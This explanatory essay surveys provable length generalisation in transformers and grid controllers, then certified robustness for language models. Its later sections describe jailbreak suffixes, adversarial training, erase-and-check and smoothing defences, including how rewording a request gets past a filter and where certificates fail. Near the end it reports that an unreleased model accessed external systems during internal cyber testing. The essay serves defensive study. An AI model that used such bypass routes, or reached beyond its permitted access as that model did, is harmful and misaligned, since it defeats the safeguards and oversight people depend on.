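*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training leads to an algorithm that works on inputs longer than those in training. The transformer writes down every intermediate result, which is called chain of thought. Its task is to track a value as a series of actions changes it. For example, a dial has positions 0 to 5, and the input states that x₁ is x₀ turned by 2, that x₂ is x₁ turned by 5, and that x₀ = 3. The transformer should write x₁ = 5 and then x₂ = 4. Parity is the version with two positions, where each action either keeps or flips the value.

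At each step, the attention layer must find the latest answer and the next instruction, which share a variable name, and the feed-forward layer must apply the instruction's action to the value. A longer problem makes only the search harder, because it contains more irrelevant statements.

Suppose the two relevant statements each receive 1,000 times as much attention as an irrelevant one. Just before the last answer, a problem with L steps contains 2L statements, so the two relevant ones together receive 99.6% of the attention for L = 5 and 86% for L = 160. If the factor is 50 instead of 1,000, these shares fall to 93% for L = 5 and 24% for L = 160. How far the network generalises therefore depends on how strongly training concentrates its attention on the relevant statements.

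Huang and colleagues compare simply transitive actions with the actions of a symmetric group. When actions are simply transitive, exactly one leads from any given value to any other, as on the dial. The actions of a symmetric group are all the rearrangements of n values. For n = 5 there are 120 rearrangements, and for any two different values, 24 of them lead from the first to the second.

For simply transitive actions, the network trains only on problems with one and two steps. The theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − 1/poly(d) on all problems with up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary, poly(d) is some power of d, and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If c were ½ and d were 10,000, the limit would be around 100 steps, up to another unspecified constant. The guarantee therefore covers inputs much longer than those in training, but not every length.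 Each variable name appears only once in a chain, so the number of available names limits how long any problem can be.

For symmetric groups, the theorem guarantees only that the network can solve problems twice as long as those in training. According to the paper's summary, the network generalises by no more than a constant factor, but the formal theorem contains no upper limit. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to distractors, which are irrelevant instructions whose action happens to give the right next value. Because attention to a distractor does no harm in training, the network learns less strongly to focus on the relevant instruction.

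The number of distractors can't fully explain their experiments, though, because the probability that a random action gives the right value is almost the same for rearrangements of five values (1/5) and a dial with six positions (1/6). Another difference, identified in the proof, is that with symmetric groups the feed-forward layer responds unequally to actions and values, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the instruction and the latest answer.

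The remedy is recursive self-training. A network that can solve problems of length 2ᵏ can also solve those of length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so it can label the longer problems itself and train on those labels. Huang and colleagues prove that the labels are correct at every stage and that, after a number of doublings proportional to log d, the network solves problems of every length that the variable names allow. With 1,024 names, that takes about ten doublings.

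If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no standard transformer with a fixed number of layers can output the final value at every length without the written steps when the task involves rearrangements of five or more values. The constant-depth constructions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* don't apply here because the automaton isn't solvable.

In the experiments, a one-layer transformer trained on five-step dial problems had near-perfect accuracy on problems with 160 steps. This test was stricter than the theorem's measure of accuracy, because the network had to build on its own earlier answers and get every one right. To succeed on 99% of 160-step problems, it can make only about one mistake per 16,000 steps. On problems that involved rearranging five values, accuracy dropped at much shorter lengths, but after self-training at lengths of 10, 20 and 40, the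 network was nearly perfect at 160 steps on these too.

Training determines much less of the network in the proofs than in the experiments. The proofs assume that the feed-forward layer learns single steps first and then stays fixed while the attention layer trains. Only two of the 25 blocks in the attention matrix can change, the two that compare variable names. Training uses the exact average gradient over all problems, and the results hold for sufficiently large d. The transformer has no positional encoding, which normally marks each symbol's position. When the researchers shuffled the instructions, the trained network still found the right ones by name.

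### When agreement on short inputs is enough

A different kind of guarantee would show that a network that is right on all short inputs must be right on all inputs, however it was trained. Such a result has long been known for finite automata. If two automata with m and n states ever give different answers, they do so on some input of at most m + n − 2 symbols.

Van Rossem and Saxe state a weaker condition for their recurrent networks: the training data must contain all rows of length up to the number of states in the correct automaton. This isn't quite enough. The correct automaton for parity has two states, so the condition requires only rows of up to two symbols. An automaton that counts ones in a cycle of three, and answers "odd" only at a count of one, is right on all of those rows but wrong on three ones. With m = 3 and n = 2, the standard bound also requires rows of three symbols,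 which expose the mistake. For parity, training on all rows of up to ten symbols is enough if the learned automaton has at most ten states.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a result of this kind for transformers without positional encodings in which every number comes from a finite set F, as it does in a computer. Its lemma compares the trained network, called the student, with a teacher, a transformer that computes the correct answers. If the two agree on every input of up to C symbols, they agree on every input of any length.

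The proof uses the fact that, in such a transformer, later symbols can add to the stored information but can't undo a change that an earlier symbol made. An automaton that tracks whether student and teacher still agree therefore never returns to a state it has left. If a long input leads to a disagreement, we can delete every symbol that leaves the state unchanged, and the shorter input still leads to the disagreement. Its length is at most that of the longest possible chain of states, which is at most C.

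The training length matters because two different rules can agree on every input up to a certain length. For example, one rule might check whether a row of a's and b's contains at least ten blocks of identical letters, and another whether it contains at least eleven. They agree on all rows of up to nine letters and first differ on a row of ten alternating letters.

The bound C is the smaller of two numbers. Suppose student and teacher have the same size, with L layers of width D and attention heads of width H. For an alphabet of s symbols, the two numbers are

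2r · L · D · |F|^(H + 1) + 1

and

the number of ways to choose s items from rL + s,

where |F| is the number of values in F and r is a constant that depends on F. With 8-bit numbers, |F| is 256, so for heads of width 64 the first bound exceeds 10¹⁵⁶. The second can be much smaller. If r were also 256, a two-layer transformer with two symbols would have C = 131,841, but with 26 symbols C would be about 10⁴⁴. With 32-bit numbers and r equal to |F|, even the two-symbol case would need inputs of about 4 × 10¹⁹ symbols.

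Nobody can check all inputs of such lengths, so Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random training data. The student sees N random inputs of up to K symbols, and its error rate on longer random inputs is at most proportional to

1 / (N · a),

where a is the probability that K random draws, each successful with probability 1/s, produce at least C successes. For s = 2 and C = 10, a is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length of the training inputs then has the same effect on the bound as using 600 times as many of them. Beyond K = 20, extra length helps little because a is already more than half of its maximum.

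Experiments support this trade-off. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 32-bit numbers on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred, and tested them on inputs five times as long as those in training. Using longer training inputs often greatly reduced the number of inputs needed. The bounds still cannot be used to certify particular networks, and they acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers.

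Other conditions limit the results. The theorem on random data assumes an idealised learner that fits all the training data, for example by drawing random weights until they fit, and doesn't cover gradient descent. It bounds the average error on random inputs, so a network could still fail on long inputs with a regular pattern. The teacher must also belong to the same class of transformers, which excludes parity because its automaton must return to the same state repeatedly.

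### Learning a controller with discrete states

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) give the learner states that can repeat and a memory that can grow. Their agent moves over an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell or stays. A small network, the controller, chooses these actions. It has a hidden vector h and, for each symbol x, a matrix A[x]. After reading x, it replaces h with A[x]·h. Two further matrices for each symbol score the symbols the agent could write and the moves it could make, and the agent takes the highest-scoring symbol and move.

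Such a controller can reproduce any automaton exactly. For parity, h needs two entries, one for "even" and one for "odd". The matrix for 0 leaves them unchanged, and the matrix for 1 swaps them. But gradient descent usually finds only approximate values. Suppose the matrix for 1 moves 99.9% of each entry to the other position and leaves 0.1% behind. In exact arithmetic, the larger entry still marks the correct state after any number of steps, but the difference between the two entries shrinks by 0.2% with each 1. After about 8,300 ones, this difference is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

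The training data are traces of an expert, a hand-written program that does the arithmetic on the grid. Each trace lists the symbols the expert read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal states. The controller learns to predict the expert's next action. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) simplifies the training and extends the tests. The table gives the number of traces and the length in digits of the longest numbers. Values for the 2025 paper are before the slash, and those for the 2026 paper are after it.

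| Task | Training traces | Longest in training | Longest tested without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 / 25 | 3 / 3 | 3,850 / 5,000 |
| Decimal addition | 225 / 250 | 3 / 3 | 2,450 / 5,000 |
| Binary multiplication | 750 / 100 | 5 / 5 | 600 / 1,000 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 / 10,000 | 5 / 5 | 180 / 1,000 |

These results are for the best controllers, and in the 2026 paper success varied with the training schedule. The 2025 tests stopped when the GPU ran out of memory, and the 2026 tests stopped at preset limits. At each length, the 2026 tests used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. For decimal addition at 5,000 digits, that is 110 of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pairs.

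The tests are also demanding because the controller must match the expert at every step. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes about 50 million steps, while the addition traces in the 2025 paper have at most 70.

### From long tests to a proof

The 2025 paper tests the controllers without proving them correct. The 2026 paper also shows that no algorithm can take any two grid agents and return a test length such that agreement up to that length implies agreement at every length. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The bound of m + n − 2 fails here because the agents have an unlimited grid as well as their internal states.

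The researchers therefore convert the trained controller into an explicit automaton and prove that this automaton is correct. They do this in two ways:

- They run the controller on random inputs, group hidden vectors that lie close together, and treat each group as a state. If the groups lead to contradictory transitions, they repeat the process with a smaller distance.
- They use a version of the controller in which each column of a matrix contains probabilities. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the researchers then replace the largest in each column with 1 and the others with 0.

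A proof for an extracted automaton matches its states with the phases of the expert's algorithm. It shows that the match holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it, so it holds for inputs of every length. Eight such proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and a more general agent, which reads the description of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) from the grid and carries out its program. This agent learned from 75 or more traces of five programs, on inputs of up to five symbols. The automata extracted from it provably run every Turing machine with a binary alphabet on every non-empty binary input.

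GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. Programs verify the finite lists of transitions, but the induction that extends the result to all lengths depends on human checking.

The proofs apply to the extracted automata. To extend them to the original neural controllers, Papazov and colleagues need further assumptions. For the first method, they assume that no future run will contradict the extracted automaton. For the second, they assume that the hidden vector stays within a fixed distance of the correct state for all inputs of all lengths. The evidence for both assumptions is finite. In one case, the extracted automaton stopped changing after 23 runs. In another, the second-largest probabilities fell to about 10⁻⁷. If errors of that size simply added up, they would break the second assumption within 50 million steps, although longer training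 made them far smaller. Using the automaton instead of the network avoids this problem and keeps the guarantee.

### What the training data and the architecture already supply

Papazov and colleagues use traces because correct answers alone may not determine an algorithm. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples, even with an unlimited supply of them. Traces make this possible in principle, but the known proof uses a slow search through all possible agents and does not cover gradient descent.

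The Neural GPU, an older network, was trained without traces on about 200,000 examples of inputs and outputs, with numbers of up to 20 digits. Its best versions could add and multiply random binary numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on some regular patterns with only a few digits. The controllers trained with traces needed far fewer examples and passed the tests on repeated digits.

But a trace also contains most of the method. It shows where to look, what to write and when to stop, and the grid stores the intermediate results. The controller only has to learn what information the expert keeps between steps, such as a carry that affects the next digit. A longer number adds more steps of the same kind but no new symbols. In the 2025 paper, the hidden vector also had as many entries as the expert had states, although later controllers succeeded with other sizes.

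Huang and colleagues' task provides a similar amount of structure. The training data give the correct value after every action, and the variable names show which statements belong together. The network has to learn what each action does and how to match the names. Henry and colleagues' transformers are trained with less structure, but they still get the correct output at every position, so each training input also provides the answers for all its prefixes.

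Even complete traces don't guarantee that the learner finds the right algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty controllers that reproduce every possible trace within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. These need 14 states for binary addition and 38 for binary multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts. Many of the trained controllers were large enough to represent the faulty rules, and most of them still passed the longest tests. No theorem explains why gradient descent avoided those rules, so the researchers have to prove each extracted automaton correct after training. They do this by comparing it with a hand-written program that already solves the task.

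## Language models: what has been certified and what has only been tested

No program is known to be correct at deciding whether a film review is positive or a request is harmful, as some programs are for arithmetic. Certificates for language models therefore cover narrower claims, usually that certain edits to a text do not change a classifier's answer. The clearest results are for small classifiers. Most of the evidence that large chatbots are robust comes from attacks that failed.

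### Certifying every combination of synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained text classifiers to withstand word substitutions. Their threat model lets an adversary replace every word in a text, choosing each replacement from a list of up to eight similar words. The lists come from a word-vector space that keeps antonyms apart, and a language model rules out nonsensical substitutions.

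The number of altered texts grows exponentially with length. If each word has five choices, including the original, a sentence of 20 words has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The median review in the IMDB film review dataset has 10³¹ versions, so no program can test them all.

Treating similar words as the same word would avoid the problem, but chains of similar words soon connect opposites. Jia and colleagues found that this approach would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group that includes both "excellent" and "terrible".

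Interval bounds cover every combination of permitted words in one calculation. The network represents each word as a vector. For each position in the text, the program finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate over the words permitted there, which gives a box that contains all their vectors. It then passes the boxes through the network, as it would with ranges of pixel values.

The box around a set of word vectors can contain points that match no word. Suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The difference between the coordinates is 0 for every word, but the box also contains (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 2. If a layer first converts each vector into the difference and the sum of its coordinates, the vectors become (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4), and the box around them gives a difference of exactly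 0. Jia and colleagues train a layer of this kind with the rest of the network. Without it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the interval bound on the worst loss. The table lists accuracy in percent on unaltered texts, under attack, and with a certificate, in that order. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and combines candidate texts. The second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, is the same as in MultiNLI.

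| Training | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 / 7.9 / 0.1 | 83 / 40.5 / 2.3 |
| With randomly altered copies | – / 35.2 / 0.3 | – / 68.5 / 7.7 |
| On interval bounds | 81 / 75.0 / 74.2 | 79 / 75.0 / 72.7 |

For the film reviews, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, which are only 0.8 points apart. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by eight points.

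The certificates cover only the listed words, not inserted or deleted words or rephrased sentences. They are useful only if the listed words preserve the label.

### Deeper text classifiers

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied similar bounds to both single-character changes and synonym substitutions. Extending them to large pretrained networks proved difficult. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval training on BERT, a pretrained transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, says that until very recently, bounding methods worked for few kinds of architecture.

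The 2022 paper's method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method in its comparison, which certified about 69%. Jia and colleagues had published a higher figure, 74.2%, so the test conditions probably differed.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes other methods that work with any architecture. One of them, SAFER, replaces words at random and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, much like randomised smoothing. In the 2022 comparison, making a model robust this way lowered its accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes this drop to the random replacements, which connect many unrelated words.

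### Training against short suffixes

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a change to the request that makes the model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks append a suffix, a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that a search program chooses. In adversarial training, developers run this search as the model trains and teach the model to refuse the altered requests. They add a second loss term on ordinary requests, which is meant to keep the model useful.

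Longer jailbreak suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) took 18 to 20 hours to train a model against 50-token suffixes and 12 to 14 hours against 20-token ones. They ask whether training on short suffixes also protects against long ones.

Their theorem concerns a much simpler task. The prompt is a list of N solved examples, each a vector x with its answer y = w·x, where w is hidden and differs from prompt to prompt. The network, a single attention layer without softmax, must predict the answer for a new x. The adversary appends M more examples, which stand for the suffix, and may move the x of each by up to ε.

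The exact worst-case loss is too complicated to analyse, so the theorem assumes training on an upper bound of it. Fu and colleagues work out the weights that this training approaches and bound the resulting error under attack. When M is at most proportional to N and ε grows like the square root of the number of coordinates, the only part of the bound that depends on suffix length is proportional to

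N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

Making the attack suffix four times as long makes this term 16 times as large, and doubling the suffix length in training cancels the increase. The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

This result describes how the bound scales, but the bound itself is weak. For vectors with ten independent coordinates of variance 1, and with N = 100 and ε² = 10, the bound on the error against 120 altered examples is 367 after training with 5 altered examples, 61 with 20 and 24 with 50. A network that ignores its prompt and always answers 0 has an error of 5, which no suffix can change. The bound is at least four times that error for any suffix lengths.

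Adversarial training also moves the network towards this useless solution. In the same example, its average prediction on unaltered prompts is 90% of the correct value without adversarial training, 26% after training with 20 altered examples and 8% after training with 50.

The experiments on real chatbots provide better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test). When the attack used the same search method as training, its success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. For other search methods, the pattern appeared only in some models, partly because training had already reduced the success rate of those attacks to almost zero. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every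 setting.

Training with longer suffixes did not give more protection against an attack that rewrites the whole request. On Vicuna, one of the five models, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5, it fell from 71% to 25% with 20 tokens and 26% with 50. The theorem doesn't cover such rewrites.

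### Altering vectors instead of text

A cheaper form of adversarial training skips the search through text. It uses gradients to alter the vectors that represent the tokens of a request. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why this should help against attacks made of real text. They study the same simplified task, with an added embedding matrix that converts each x into another vector. Up to constant factors, their bound on the error under attack is

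(1 + Mρ²/N²) · S / (s⁴ + ε⁴) + 1,

where ε is now the size of the changes to the vectors in training and ρ the size of the attacker's changes to the original inputs. S is the sum of the fourth powers of the embedding matrix's singular values, and s is the smallest of them.

Fu and Wang conclude that a larger ε makes the network more robust. But the formula treats the trained embedding matrix as fixed, and training can change it. If all its singular values grew in proportion to ε, the fraction S / (s⁴ + ε⁴) would stay the same and the bound would not improve.

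The formula also gives a reason to avoid very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang penalise their variance. In the table, the percentage before the slash is the success rate of one suffix attack, and the percentage after it is the share of comparisons in which a language model preferred the chatbot's answers to those of Davinci003, an older model.

| Model | Before training | Altered vectors | Altered vectors + penalty |
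|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 76.9 | 12.6 / 36.7 | 16.4 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 91.0 | 7.4 / 15.8 | 7.6 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 86.7 | 23.6 / 67.5 | 15.6 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 / 86.0 | 3.4 / 45.7 | 2.4 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 91.1 | 20.6 / 77.1 | 16.8 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 64.0 | 18.0 / 41.8 | 16.0 / 40.4 |

Both methods made the attack much less successful, but they often made the models much less useful too. The penalty improved Vicuna's answers and worsened Llama 3's. Its effect is hard to isolate because the runs with the penalty also weighted the adversarial loss only a fifth as heavily. In separate tests, Fu and Wang found that changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

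### Checking shortened copies of a prompt

A guarantee can also come from a procedure that runs each time someone sends a prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose one called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, the program works as follows:

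1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If someone appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the program rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. The program therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter catches of the same requests without an attack.

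With Llama 2 as the filter, this certified share was 92% on 520 harmful requests. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter caught all 120 of its test requests. But even if it missed 2% of harmful requests overall, it would catch all 120 in a random sample about 9% of the time.

The certificate depends on the filter detecting the harmful request on its own, so an attacker who rewords the request to get past the filter doesn't need a suffix. The certificate also covers only missed harmful prompts, since a filter that labels every text harmful would get a perfect score. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately. At d = 20, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the small classifier.

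The procedure needs much more computation to protect against a broader range of attacks. For a 30-token prompt, protecting against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. Allowing those tokens to form a block anywhere in the prompt raises the number to 411, and protecting against up to six scattered tokens takes 768,212. In the tests, protection against six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier.

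More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe text, the program would reject 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and 34% with 411. Checking a random 30% of the versions still caught more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but this faster method has no certificate.

### Votes among altered copies

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, but according to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the certificate needs the extra assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. In that paper's tests, the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, so the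 assumption rarely held.

The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a majority of 11 copies resists with probability 98.8%. If the probability is only 0.4, the majority resists 25% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images needs no such assumption, because its radius is calculated from votes on the input itself. Here the probability depends on the attacker's prompt, and a new attack may still work after character changes that stop the ones tested. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a method that also works for closed models.

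In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge requests in which random tokens are hidden, then take a vote over many such versions of each request. They report that, with 70% of the tokens visible, the decision is certified against an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

Their proof doesn't support this figure. If 70% of the tokens are visible in each version, a single changed token appears in 70% of the versions, so it could control the majority. The theorem states a weaker condition than its proof derives, and the derived condition doesn't certify even one changed token at this setting. With the 100,000 samples they used, even the weaker condition could certify at most seven changed tokens. Showing only 10% of the tokens would allow valid certificates for up to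 six, but accuracy on a general knowledge test then drops to 34%, from 68% when most tokens are visible. In testing, the method reduced the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result doesn't certify robustness.

### Why language behaviour is hard to specify

Synonym lists work for film reviews because replacing a word with a close synonym rarely changes the verdict, but nobody can list all the ways to rephrase a request. Jailbreaks also don't have to be small or hard to notice because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a person who wants a harmful answer has no reason to hide the alteration from human readers. A complete threat model would have to include every wording of the same request, and deciding which texts qualify is itself a difficult language task.

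A second problem is specifying which open-ended answers are acceptable. A classifier has a few classes and a margin between them, while a chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. In the experiments on adversarial training, another language model judged whether an answer was harmful, so a proof about its verdicts would not rule out harmful answers that it misjudged. A simpler rule, such as requiring the answer to begin with a refusal, is easy to check, but the model could refuse in the first sentence and help in the second. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful results even for translation.

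Models that use tools are harder still to certify. They read web pages and files, and their own actions affect what they read next. The threat model would have to include everything these sources might contain and everything the actions might change. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each step is correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, a task of 1,000 steps goes right only 37% of the time. A specification for single steps may not be enough, because steps that each look harmless can do harm together.

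### What developers offer in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework describes processes for assessing and mitigating severe risks from models the company has released and, in some cases, from models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. Such processes can rely on tests and safeguards without proving anything about a model's outputs.

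In August, OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. Isolation, network and permission controls limit what a model can access, whatever it has learned in training. A certificate against altered prompts would have addressed the incident only if an altered prompt had caused it.

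Developers can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A certificate can support one step of such an argument. For example, erase-and-check could support the claim that a suffix of up to 20 tokens can't hide a request that the filter would detect without it. Claims about reworded requests or tool use would need other evidence, such as attack tests and limits on access.

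No certified training result for a frontier-scale model appears to be public. Cheng and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model may be the largest for which anyone has claimed certificates from such training, but an error in their theorem leaves that claim unproven.
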